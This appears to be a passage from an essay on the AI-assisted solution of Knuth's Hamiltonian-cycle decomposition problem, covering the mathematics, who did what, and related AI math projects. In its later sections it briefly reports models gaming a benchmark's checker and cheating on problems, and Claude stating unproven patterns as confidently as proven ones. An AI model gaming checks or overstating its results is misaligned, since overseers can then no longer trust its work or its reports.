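| s = m−1 | any other j | 120 |

The coordinate i affects the rule only through s. At m = 101, the rule departs from 012 at only 2% of the vertices. Knuth thinks it is probably the simplest rule computationally, though perhaps not the one with the simplest proof. It is Claude-like, so it had to be among his 760, and he found it there as number 369. He wrote that he would have discovered it himself if he had taken the time to go through the whole list. He had looked at only a sample when he remarked earlier that he had found nothing nicer.

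Reitbauer told Knuth on 6 March that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Knuth does not report how Reitbauer found the rule itself.

The proof in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* uses return maps throughout. Cycle 0 normally bumps i in every fiber except the last, where it bumps j. One round therefore takes (i, j) to (i−1, j+1) and leaves i+j unchanged. The only exception is when j = m−1, where the cycle bumps k instead of i in fiber 0, so i+j drops by 1 as j wraps to 0. Like digits on an odometer, j changes every round and i+j changes only when j wraps, so the return map is a single cycle for every m, odd or even. Cycle 2 works the same way, with i−j in place of i+j.

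Cycle 1 is the only one that requires m to be odd. It bumps j in all m−2 middle fibers, so j goes down by 2 per round. It bumps i in fiber 0 if j = m−1, and in the last fiber if j is 0 there, which happens when the round began with j = 2. In all other cases it bumps k in those two fibers. For odd m, 2 shares no factor with m, so over m rounds j takes each value once and i goes up by 2. The return map is therefore a single cycle of length m².

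When m is even, j keeps its parity from round to round, so the positions split into two halves. Because m−1 is odd and 2 is even, i goes up by exactly 1 during each pass through either half. Each half then forms one loop, so cycle 1 consists of two loops of equal length.

Return maps make it easy to work out how the known rules for odd m break down at the smallest even size that has a decomposition. Park gives the figures for his own rule, in which one cycle splits into m+2 loops whenever m is even:

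| Rule, applied to m = 4 | Loops in cycle 0 | Loops in cycle 1 | Loops in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reitbauer's | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Park's | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Reitbauer's rule is one loop away from a decomposition, at m = 4 and at every larger even size.

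## The even case: where Claude stalled and how others finished

Claude's rule works only for odd m. At m = 4, it produces ten loops instead of three cycles. Stappers had Claude try the even sizes twice, but neither attempt produced a rule. Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, had obtained one from a different model by 4 March.

### Two attempts

Stappers first asked Claude to try even m right after its success with odd m. He told Knuth that after a while it seemed to get stuck. In the end Claude could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, which Stappers found "very weird", and he stopped the search. Knuth does not report how long this took or what Claude tried.

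On 2 March Stappers tried again with the same model and let it run for about four hours. He mentions no breakdown this time, and Claude made some progress. It found solutions for individual sizes but no construction that covers them all.

Some accounts conflate the two attempts. Engineer's Codex, for example, says Claude got stuck after about four hours, which combines the length of the second attempt with the outcome of the first. In the first attempt, Claude lost the ability to do the work at all, while in the second it spent hours working on the wrong task.

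Commenters on Hacker News guessed that the first attempt failed because the model's context had filled up. This is plausible, since the session already contained 31 explorations with their programs and output. A fresh run a few days later could write programs again, so the problem probably lay in the state of the session rather than the model's ability. But Stappers described only the symptoms, and the unexplained random errors that had already made him restart Claude several times that day could also have caused the final breakdown. Nobody has published a log that would show the cause.

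### Four hours of search

Claude's last program from 2 March used fibers to set up part of a direction rule, much as in the odd case, and then searched for the rest. Claude had already run many programs that used simulated annealing or backtracking. According to Stappers, it spent the last part of the run mostly speeding up the search "instead of looking for an actual construction".

After exploration 25, Claude had given up on annealing and changed its approach. Stappers's description gives no sign of a similar change on 2 March. A faster search was also of little use to Knuth, because Stappers had already solved every size from 4 to 16.

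At some point Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's open-source toolkit OR-Tools. The user lists yes-or-no variables and the conditions they must satisfy, and the solver searches for values that satisfy them all. Here there can be one variable for each combination of an arc and a cycle, which makes 9m³ variables, or 576 for m = 4. The local condition is that each arc belongs to exactly one cycle. The global condition, that each cycle is a single loop, is normally awkward to handle, but CP-SAT has a built-in constraint for it called AddCircuit. The solver can use this constraint during the search to rule out choices that would close a loop too early, whereas an annealing program has to follow the route to detect a short loop.

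CP-SAT found solutions within seconds, which Stappers called better progress. Like the annealing, though, the solver returns a table for only one size. His advice improved the existing search for solutions but did not point Claude towards a general rule.

### A parity obstruction

The even sizes are harder for a reason that Park found while working on the problem independently. It concerns the number of loops.

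For m = 4, the plain rule uses 012 at every vertex and gives each cycle 16 loops of four moves, or 48 loops in all. A decomposition has only three. Swapping arcs between two cycles is one way to reduce that number. Suppose cycles 0 and 1 swap at 000. Cycle 1 then enters 100 from both 000 and 130, so the two cycles must also swap at 130. That forces a swap at 220, then one at 310, which closes the chain without a collision.

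After these four swaps, cycles 0 and 1 each have a single loop of 16 vertices where k = 0, instead of four loops of four. Each has lost three loops, so the total has dropped from 48 to 42.

The total number of loops always changes by an even number. A swap along a chain of L vertices moves cycle 0's destinations one place along the chain and cycle 1's destinations one place the other way. Either shift is equivalent to L−1 exchanges of two destinations. Each exchange cuts one loop in two or joins two loops into one, so it changes the number of loops by 1. Both cycles' loop counts therefore change by an odd number if L−1 is odd and by an even number if L−1 is even, and in both cases the sum of the two changes is even.

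The plain rule has 3m² loops. When m is even, 3m² is even, and swaps along chains keep the number of loops even. A decomposition has three loops, an odd number, so no sequence of these swaps can turn the plain rule into a decomposition. When m is odd, 3m² is odd, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

Park states the argument in terms of signs. Each cycle moves every vertex to another one, so it is a permutation of the m³ vertices. A permutation has sign +1 if an even number of exchanges produces it, and −1 if an odd number does. A loop of N vertices takes N−1 exchanges. When m is even, a Hamiltonian cycle is a single loop with an even number of vertices, m³, so its sign is −1, and the product of three such signs is −1. In the plain rule, each cycle has m² loops of length m. Each loop has sign −1, but m² is even, so all three cycles have sign +1 and the product of their signs is +1. Swapping along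 a chain multiplies two of the three signs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.

The obstruction applies to Claude's rule for odd m, and also to Park's and Reitbauer's. In each of their fibers one cycle bumps the same coordinate everywhere and the other two trade places, and swaps along chains can produce any such arrangement from the plain rule. On even grids, the total number of loops is therefore always even:

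| Rule | Loops at m = 4 | Loops at m = 6 | Loops at m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 012 everywhere | 48 | 108 | 192 |
| Claude's | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Park's rule for odd m | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Reitbauer's | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A decomposition | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No rule of this type can come closer than Reitbauer's, because the smallest even number above 3 is 4.

The argument also applies to each fiber. A cycle's return map consists of m steps, one for each fiber, and its sign is the product of their signs. The three steps out of a plain fiber have a sign product of +1. For a decomposition with even m, the product over all fibers must be −1, so an odd number of fibers must have a product of −1. At least one fiber therefore needs an arrangement that swaps cannot produce from the plain rule.

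### What the obstruction excludes

When m is even, parity rules out any version of Claude's rule in which the permutation in each fiber depends on a single coordinate, whatever the special values are and whichever coordinate each fiber uses. The pattern that Claude noticed in exploration 30, which led directly to its success with odd m, therefore could not work for even m.

This does not explain why the attempt on 2 March ended without a rule. Claude's searches found decompositions, so they must have left at least one fiber free to take an arrangement of the required kind. Claude may have spent part of either attempt trying to adapt its odd rule directly, which could not have worked, but Stappers does not mention it. Claude could not have learned of the obstruction from Park's paper, which came out later in March, but counting loops at a few even sizes would have strongly hinted at it.

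The obstruction requires something new in at least one fiber, but the rest of the grid can stay plain, so a rule for even m need not be complicated.

### A rule from one model and a proof from another

Ho wrote to Knuth on 4 March that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had generated a program that gives a decomposition for every even m from 8 up. He had tested it for all even m from 8 to 200, which takes about 612 million moves, and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. The grid for m = 2000 has 8 billion vertices.

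This was the kind of general rule Claude had failed to find, but Ho did not expect it to be easy to prove by hand. He thought the pattern "far more chaotic" than in the odd case. The rule keeps 012 in all but two neighbouring fibers, so all the irregularity that the even case requires has to occur in those two. By the parity argument, exactly one of them must have a sign product of −1.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro at about this time, and Ho gave it a short prompt. He asked for a rigorous proof that the program always yields three cycles of length m³ when m is even and at least 8, preferably with some insight into why it works. He also asked whether there are simpler constructions. For context he linked to Knuth's note, which contained Claude's rule and the proof for odd m. The model returned a 14-page paper with an exposition and a proof. Ho told Knuth that the paper was entirely the machine's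 work and that he had not needed to edit it.

Claude's task on 2 March was to find an unknown rule, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro received a fixed rule and a worked proof of a related theorem. The rule had passed tests at about a hundred sizes, so it was very probably correct. GPT-5.4 Pro could therefore concentrate on finding the structure in the program, whose pattern Ho considered very complex.

The proof also completed the answer to Knuth's original question, since a decomposition is now known to exist for every m above 2. Knuth had proved that Claude's rule works for odd m, GPT-5.4 Pro's proof covers even m from 8 up, and Stappers had solutions for m = 4 and m = 6. Knuth announced on 6 March that the even case was "no longer in doubt", six days after he first described it as open.

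### Two models that shared their data

Keston Aquino-Michaels also wrote to Knuth in time for the revision of 6 March. He had worked with two language-model agents, GPT and Claude, that shared their data and, in Knuth's view, had complementary skills. This work produced another decomposition for odd m and a rule for even m that Knuth called elegant and considerably simpler than Ho's. Aquino-Michaels also pointed Knuth to the paper by Darijani, Miraftab and Morris on Hamiltonian paths.

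Aquino-Michaels described the method in a 20-page paper, "Completing Claude's cycles", and called it multi-agent structured exploration in the subtitle. Knuth was especially interested in the paper's analysis of how the joint work proceeded, and thought it might matter for how people tackle new problems. Knuth's summary only outlines the protocol and does not specify which agent found which rule, what data they exchanged or how much Aquino-Michaels steered them.

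The approach resembles Reitbauer's work on the simplest odd rule, since both men used a GPT model and a Claude model together. In Ho's case, one model also worked from another's output, but in sequence. The first wrote a program, and the second explained it. Stappers used a single model and supplied it with reminders and, on 2 March, a solver.

There is too little evidence to conclude that a second model makes the difference. Ho found his rule with one model. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro are different systems from Claude Opus 4.6, and those who wrote to Knuth in March may have built on his note, which was already online. Any failed attempts by other readers would not appear in Knuth's account.

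Aquino-Michaels had checked the simpler rule by computer up to m = 2000, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), but there was still no proof for arbitrary even m. For some months, only the more complicated even rule had a proof.

### Park's proof for every m

In March, Park proved that a decomposition exists for every m ≥ 3, and included a version of the proof in Lean. His proof does not rely on Claude's rule or Ho's. For odd m, he gets his rule by applying five swaps to the plain rule. He had shown that swaps cannot work for even m, so he designed a new rule for that case, which he calls Route E.

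Route E differs from the plain rule only in the first three fibers. For m that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 6, it is:

| Fiber | Permutation |
|---|---|
| s = 0 | 120, with exceptions along three lines and at two further vertices |
| s = 1 | 102 if i = 0, otherwise 201 |
| s = 2 | 210 if j = 0, otherwise 012 |
| s = 3 and above | 012 |

Fibers 1 and 2 each depend on a single coordinate, like the fibers in Claude's rule, so their sign products are +1. Fiber 0 must therefore have sign product −1, and it is the only complicated fiber. Its exceptions are the three lines i = 0, j = 1 and k = 0, with adjustments at their ends, plus two more vertices. There are 3m−1 exceptions in total, which is 17 of the fiber's 36 vertices at m = 6 but only 35 of 144 at m = 12.

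The proof follows each cycle from one visit to fiber 0 to the next. Only the first three moves need checking, because every later move bumps the cycle's own coordinate. From an ordinary vertex, for instance, cycle 1 bumps k, then i, and then j for the rest of the round. This raises both i and k by 1, so i−k stays the same. The cycle therefore runs along a lane of vertices with the same i−k and changes lanes only at an exception.

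A second reduction then lets Park ignore almost everything the cycle does within a lane. He records only its visits to one chosen vertex in each of the m lanes, noting which lane comes next and how many rounds that takes. If the cycle visits all m lanes before repeating one, and the numbers of rounds add up to m², the number of vertices in the fiber, then it has visited the whole fiber.

When m leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 6, the same kind of exceptions makes cycles 0 and 2 single loops but leaves cycle 1 split into three. Park shows that small corrections at the ends of the lines cannot join these three loops. He therefore adds further exceptions along the line i = 1, which change the order in which the cycle passes through the lanes. The smallest case, m = 4, is too small for either version, so he gives a table for it.

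Park's paper adds to the results that had reached Knuth by 6 March by putting odd and even m in a single framework and explaining why they need different rules. It also removes the need for tables when m = 6.

### Proofs for the simple even rules

After the question of existence in the even case had been settled, two projects at Google took up the narrower problem of proving that particular short rules work.

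Lin and colleagues built Stellar Colosseum, a system that organizes many calls to a language model into one long piece of research. It first develops several strategies in parallel and uses other model calls to look for flaws in each. Once a strategy is specific enough, the system divides the planned proof into sections and records which sections depend on which, so that it can work on independent sections at the same time. Finally, it reviews the assembled proof as a whole and, if it finds a fatal defect, sends the proof back for repairs or a new strategy.

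Knuth's problem served as a test of long proofs. Michael Brenner, Lin, Woodruff and a fourth colleague had described a second simple rule for even m. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system produced a 46-page proof draft for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page draft for the second. Both are much longer than GPT-5.4 Pro's 14 pages on the more complicated rule. Page counts depend on style, but Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the length. A few short instructions can interact in many ways at the boundaries of the grid, and a proof must account for all of them for every even m.

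Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, worked on the same material in Lean. Their system, which also uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, first tries to prove a statement directly. If that fails, it proposes smaller lemmas, and Lean checks that the statement follows from them before the system starts proving them. Another model call rejects lemmas that are no easier than the original statement. The system saves every proved lemma for use elsewhere in the proof.

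Brenner and his colleagues supplied the informal proof for the even case. LEAP formalized one part of it, the claim that the planar movement of one of the three cycles forms a single loop of length m². This is in effect a statement about one return map. The informal argument for this claim takes about 20 pages, and the Lean proof is more than 5,000 lines long. A complete check of the rule would also have to cover the other two cycles and show that there are no collisions.

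Google (2026), in its announcement of 31 August, lists "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among seven open problems that its agents had solved, "verified in Lean with 40+ page proofs". The two papers report less than this. Kung and colleagues report a Lean proof for one subproblem, and Lin and colleagues report long proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The announcement names a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it may refer to further work. The existence of decompositions for even m was already settled by then, and Park had a Lean proof of it.

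The results answer different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a decomposition exist for every odd m above 1? | Yes: Knuth's proof of Claude's rule |
| Does one exist for every even m from 8 upwards? | Yes: GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Ho's rule |
| Is there a single proof for all m from 3 upwards? | Yes: Park's, with a version in Lean |
| Does Aquino-Michaels's simpler even rule always work? | Tests up to m = 2000, then a 46-page proof draft from Stellar Colosseum |
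| Does the second simple even rule always work? | A 75-page proof draft from Stellar Colosseum |

### More than three dials

Park then asked the same question for more dials. With d dials, each vertex has d outgoing arcs, and the task is to divide all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. In April he solved the case of five dials for odd m. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus* (2026) deals with seven dials, again for odd m. By September Park had a proof for all d ≥ 2 and m ≥ 3.

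The parity obstruction reappears there in a more general form. The plain rule for d dials has d × mᵈ⁻¹ loops, which is an even number when m is even. A decomposition has d loops, so the parities conflict only when d is odd. In that case, swaps along chains can at best leave d+1 loops, one too many, as in Reitbauer's rule.

For odd d ≥ 7, Park deliberately constructs a rule with this near miss, one loop too many. He then removes the extra loop with a change that involves three cycles at once, which, unlike swaps between two cycles, can alter the parity. The change affects m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, regardless of the number of dials. At m = 4, that is 39 vertices out of 16,384 for seven dials, or out of 262,144 for nine. Three and five dials need separate constructions.

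Park also describes in his papers how he used AI. For five dials, he credits GPT-5.5 Pro with helping him explore the proof, including designing the table for the one irregular layer. GPT-5.5 Codex helped draft the Lean version, and Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the writing. In his September disclosure, he says that generative AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, calculations, Lean code and exposition. He names GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Codex for odd m, and GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for even m. Park chose the research direction and proof strategy himself.

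## What one session can show about AI exploration

Park stated in his papers which parts of his work he had left to AI. Nobody wrote such a statement for the February session, but Knuth's note is detailed enough for readers to divide most of the credit between the people and the AI.

### Who did what

Knuth posed the problem, solved the smallest case and proved that Claude's rule is correct. Stappers solved the next thirteen sizes, which made it likely that solutions exist in general. He also had the idea of giving the problem to a model, kept the log going and tested the result up to m = 101. Claude reformulated the problem, wrote the programs and found the rule.

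Knuth credited Claude with solving his problem, which is fair to the search for a rule but leaves out his own proof.

Nobody had asked Claude for the proof, but a model could probably have written that too, since Reitbauer and Ho got proofs of other rules from language models about a week later.

Knuth's problem asks the solver to find a decomposition, which implies that one exists. Stappers's tables gave good grounds for that assumption, though Claude apparently never saw them. If Stappers had instead asked whether decompositions exist for all m above 2, Claude would also have had to consider that the answer might be no.

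Claude seems to have narrowed the problem to odd m by itself, since Knuth mentions no instruction to skip even m. This was a good decision, because no rule of the kind Claude found can work for even m.

### Reasoning or search

Readers of the note disagreed about what kind of achievement it describes. A columnist for TUG, the TeX Users Group, had not known until then that a language model could do "such reasoning". Kadin2048 (2026), a Mastodon user, read the note after a few "breathless" articles about it and found Claude's part "pretty mechanistic". Knuth's view is closer to the columnist's. He calls the result an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

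The session can reasonably be called a search. Many of the explorations were programs that looked for solutions, and these programs produced every solution Claude had before exploration 31. Even the pattern that led to the rule was in a table produced by simulated annealing, which Claude reread in exploration 30.

However, each search returned a table for a single size rather than a general rule. A model that only searched until something worked would have ended the hour with a collection of tables. The later attempt on the even sizes ended roughly that way, though the even case is also harder.

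Exploration 29 looks like the best evidence for reasoning, since Claude reportedly proved there that a whole approach could not work. The strength of that evidence depends on the proof, which Knuth does not print. For m = 3, a program could have tested every case. The approach fixes cycle 0 everywhere except at the nine vertices of the hyperplane, and rotation then determines the other two cycles. That leaves 3⁹ = 19,683 candidates, few enough to check in seconds. If all of them failed, no rule of this kind could work for every odd m from 3 up. Claude may have run this check, which would make exploration 29 a well-chosen search, or it may have argued for general m, which would be deduction in the ordinary sense.

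Either way, Claude used the result differently from the annealing results. It stopped trying to repair the near miss from exploration 27 and went back to older material. It is harder to show that the proof led to the rule, which does not use rotation.

The rereading in exploration 30 is stronger evidence. Claude had produced the solution ten explorations earlier and, as far as Knuth reports, ran no new search before noticing the pattern. It already had the data and only needed to describe them better, by noticing that the permutation in each fiber depends on one coordinate.

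Claude needed little luck to get a table with such a pattern, at least if the table was for m = 3. Of the 120 collision-free ways to fill a fiber at that size, 24 depend only on i, 24 only on j and 24 only on k. Each group includes the same 6 uniform fillings, so 3 × 18 + 6 = 60 fillings depend on at most one coordinate. That is half of all fillings, so with three fibers, one collision-free table in eight has the pattern in all of them. The share among actual decompositions may differ, but a search that found a few solutions had a reasonable chance of finding a suitable one. Someone still had to examine that solution to see what each fiber depended on.

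Having a solution and recognizing it are different things, as Knuth found when he overlooked Reitbauer's simple rule in his own census.

To turn the pattern into a rule, Claude also had to guess that all the middle fibers of a larger grid could share one set of instructions. Annealing at m = 3 could not have supplied that guess.

The log also contains evidence that Claude's reasoning had limits. Claude overlooked the full answer in the layout from exploration 21 and ran more annealing instead. Earlier, it had tried to find two cycles in the arcs left over from its serpentine, which is impossible.

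The session therefore fits neither description well. Claude used searches to get examples and made progress by drawing conclusions from them, sometimes much later than it could have. People who use computers to work on such problems often work the same way. The log cannot settle whether the model reasons in some deeper sense, because its entries are summaries the model wrote for its own use. They show whether later steps used earlier results, but not what happened inside the model between steps.

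### Why the problem suited this method

In Knuth's problem, a short program can show that a rule is wrong, and nobody has to judge whether the rule is good enough. Because the rule must work at every size, a program that cheated by storing the solutions for m = 3 and m = 5 would fail at m = 7.

Few problems that ask for a rule are this convenient. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci et al., 2026) collects 29 open problems that also ask for a simple rule behind computed data. In a typical one, the solver receives a family of polynomials and a family of geometric paths, and must find a quantity to compute from each path so that the coefficients count the paths with each value of that quantity. A program can assign values to paths arbitrarily until the totals match, which explains nothing. The checks therefore include a second language model that judges whether the rule is natural,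 and a mathematician must review whatever passes.

Cainelli and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model much newer than Claude Opus 4.6, two hours on each problem. None of its solutions passed both the program and the judge. The model often decided a problem was too hard and turned to gaming the checker. OpenAI's unreleased models did better, proposing solutions to 21 of the problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these genuine. At least 4 of the 21 relied on some form of cheating.

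These problems are probably harder than Knuth's. Mathematicians needed eight years to find one well-known rule of this type, the "bounce" of a path. But the results show how much Claude's success may have depended on the problem. Small cases were so quick to test that Claude lost only a minute or two on a bad idea.

The problem also had many valid rules, including the 760 in Knuth's census, so Claude could miss one and still find a different one ten explorations later. If there had been only one valid rule, the same hour of work might well have produced no solution.

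### Limits of the evidence

Knuth's note describes one success. Stappers told him about the session because it had worked, and a failed session probably wouldn't have become a paper. Even if this was Stappers's only attempt, one success is little evidence of how often the method works. A method that works one time in twenty has a one in twenty chance of working on the first try, so the success rate could be that low. If there were earlier unreported attempts, it could be lower still.

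Nobody has published a control run either. To test whether the log helped, someone could give Claude Opus 4.6 the same problem twenty times with Stappers's instruction and twenty times without it. At an hour per run, this would take about forty hours. The model would have to run without web access, because the solution is now online, and newer models would be unsuitable because they may have learned the solution in training.

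There is also no count of other problems on which the same approach failed. Cainelli and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their list of problems and time limit, then published the failures along with the successes. Stappers chose a single problem, which happened to have the convenient features described above.

A transcript of Stappers's session would resolve some of the remaining questions, such as whether any of the reminders contained a hint, but none is known to be public. Knuth's note does link to a record of GPT-5.4 Pro's work on the proof for even m.

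### Other documented sessions

Some later projects left better records. Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, reconstructed from their logs how they and Claude Opus 4.5 found a theorem about Latin squares. Mizuno (2026), in *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem*, released the visible transcript of his work with ChatGPT on finding the largest possible network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are at most five steps apart. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, described two months of work with Claude and listed its errors. OpenAI published the prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which Howlett (2026) describes in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture states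 that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together cover every link exactly twice.

| Problem | Design | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's cycles (February) | Claude Opus 4.6, 31 explorations in about an hour | Log, restarts and reminders, then tests and a proof | A rule for every odd m |
| Latin squares (March) | Claude Opus 4.5 with algebra software, a solver and annealing, about 15 sessions over five days | Changed the research question | An exact lower bound, verified in Lean |
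| Degree/diameter (May) | GPT-5.5 Pro on the ordinary ChatGPT website, 52 rounds in six days | General constraints and many requests to continue | Two new records |
| Cycle double cover (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 64 agents in parallel | A prompt designed to keep the model working | A proof of the conjecture |
| Five challenge problems (June to August) | Claude, one long conversation per problem | Chose the problems, ran the programs, demanded checks | Five problems solved, two more partly solved |

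By late 2026 AI had solved much harder problems than Knuth's, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The less famous projects are more useful for studying how such work proceeds, because their records include failures.

#### Logs

The Latin squares project had a more elaborate version of plan.md. Claude read a project file at the start of each session and updated it at the end. The file listed the results so far, the open questions and the approaches that had failed, some of them marked "do not retry". Xia and colleagues credit this record with keeping Claude away from a dead end in the session that produced the theorem.

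Padhi came to a similar solution because Claude kept repeating itself. It would propose a way to simplify a question, run into an obstacle, and then propose another that led to the same obstacle in different notation. Left alone, it could do this for hours. Padhi stopped these loops by making Claude list what it had already ruled out and compare each new proposal with the list. He also asked it to state in advance what would prove a proposal wrong. When it could not, the proposal was almost always a reworded version of an earlier one.

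Both projects required the model to consult its notes, whereas Stappers's instruction only required Claude to write them. This may be one reason Claude took so long to return to the solution from exploration 20.

A separate log is not essential, though. Mizuno used none for most of his project and still got two records from one long conversation. The conversation preserved the earlier attempts, and ChatGPT may have managed its context in ways he could not see. None of these projects compared work with and without a log, so the only evidence from them for keeping one is that the people involved found it useful.

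#### Changes of direction

A human made the most important decision in the Latin squares project. A Latin square is an n × n array in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and every column. The distance between two rows is the sum, over all symbols, of how many columns apart the symbol's two copies are. In a perfectly balanced square, this distance is n(n+1)/3 for every pair of rows.

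Claude first looked for algebraic recipes for balanced squares and found none that worked in general. The researcher then changed the question to how close a square can get to perfect balance when n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Perfect balance is impossible for these n because n(n+1)/3 is not a whole number. Xia and colleagues write that Claude had not proposed this change and that the project would have remained stuck without it.

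Claude needed about an hour with the new question. For n = 13 the ideal total is 60⅔. The total for each of the 78 pairs of rows must differ from this by at least ⅓, so the imbalance is at least 26, but simulated annealing got no lower than 69.3. To explain the gap, Claude looked at the best arrangement and noticed that all its totals were even. It then proved that the totals are even in every Latin square. The closest possible totals are therefore 60 and 62. Since the average over all pairs is always 60⅔, the best case has two-thirds of the pairs at 60 and one-third at 62. The imbalance is then 78 × 8/9 = 69⅓, the value annealing had reached.

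As in exploration 30, annealing produced an example that explained nothing by itself, and Claude found a simple regularity in it that led to a general result. This similarity makes it less likely that exploration 30 was a fluke, though Xia and colleagues also report a project that succeeded.

In Mizuno's project, the connection between human guidance and progress is less clear. Most of GPT-5.5 Pro's ideas in the first 21 rounds led nowhere. Some candidates came numerically close, but their remaining faults were too spread out for a small change to fix. Claude's near miss with the three serpentines had the same weakness. In round 23 Mizuno asked for a new principle, and the reply contained the central idea of the final construction, which splits the design of a huge network into two small independent problems.

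But the first complete network came in round 36, at the end of eight consecutive rounds in which Mizuno had only told the model to continue. Of his 44 requests to continue, 31 added no guidance. Mizuno therefore does not claim that his interventions caused the progress. Stappers's reminders may also have worked simply as prompts to continue, even though they mentioned the log.

Padhi found that Claude rarely stopped on its own, so he had to decide when an approach was exhausted. OpenAI's prompt suggests the opposite problem, since it told the model not to dismiss the conjecture just because it was unsolved and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Howlett that most of the prompt served to make the model put in the necessary effort. The same model can give up too soon on a famous problem and still persist too long with a particular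 method.

Compared with these projects, Claude changed direction unusually well in February. It abandoned annealing, then the three serpentines, and went back to the fibers, all without any reported advice. The same model showed no such flexibility on the even sizes in March, so the ability was unreliable.

#### Checking

Padhi's list of errors shows why the short test program was so valuable in Knuth's problem. In one case, rounding errors in a program ruined every entry of a large table, and the program reported that no solution existed. In another, a wrong sign corrupted two days of results. Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university calculus course, caught every error on the list by comparing results with values he knew from elsewhere. When he read the work, wrong arguments looked as convincing as correct ones.

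One of the errors resembles what happened in the February session. Claude proposed several patterns in the game of Chomp that held for five consecutive values and failed at the next, and it reported them with the same confidence as proven identities. In Knuth's problem, it announced a perfect decomposition after testing five consecutive odd sizes. That pattern did continue, but Knuth's proof was needed to establish it.

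Other models can help with checking, within limits. In the Latin squares project, Claude's first proof used a property that only some Latin squares have. Four models reviewed the draft, and one found the mistake. The review also produced a confident suggestion for a formula that would give nearly balanced squares, but experiments showed it was wrong. Xia and colleagues concluded that the models were reliable critics but unreliable sources of new claims. They had the final bound checked in Lean, with about 340 lines of code.

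Mizuno reduced his result to a finite list of conditions that a program can check. This would not have been enough for Knuth's problem, which covers infinitely many sizes.

### Knuth's later assessment

Knuth had just learned of a single success when the note appeared, and he responded with delight and some reserve. He opened with "Shock! Shock!" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". At the end of the 6 March version, he asked readers not to send him further thoughts on the subject. He wanted to return to his book and to stories he was better qualified to tell than "stories about LLMs".

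Nine months later, he chose the subject for his annual Christmas lecture, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". The abstract on Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026) describes the new tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago", but now "amazingly helpful". In February he had praised what a model had done for Stappers, but for the December lecture he planned to draw on his own experience of writing new parts of the book and revising the published volumes. The abstract still has "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, as the note had "generative AI".

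*Donald Knuth, Near The End* (hiblick, 2026) confirms that he gave the lecture on 3 December. According to Faisal, he said that he had felt the world shift in December 2025, two months before the cycle problem, and that an AI agent had since found a deep error in one of his proofs and suggested a correction. Faisal reports that the recording is not public yet, so these details are second-hand.

Knuth described the drawback of such help in *Moratorium* (2026), a notice on his website. Readers with language models now find errors in his books faster than he can read their reports, and most of the recent reports repeat earlier ones. He will not look at reports sent after 25 November until he can publish updated lists of known errors. He does not dismiss the reports, but he insists on verifying everything himself. He had one result from a model to check in February, but by November, he wrote,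 he had "less than zero" time available for checking.
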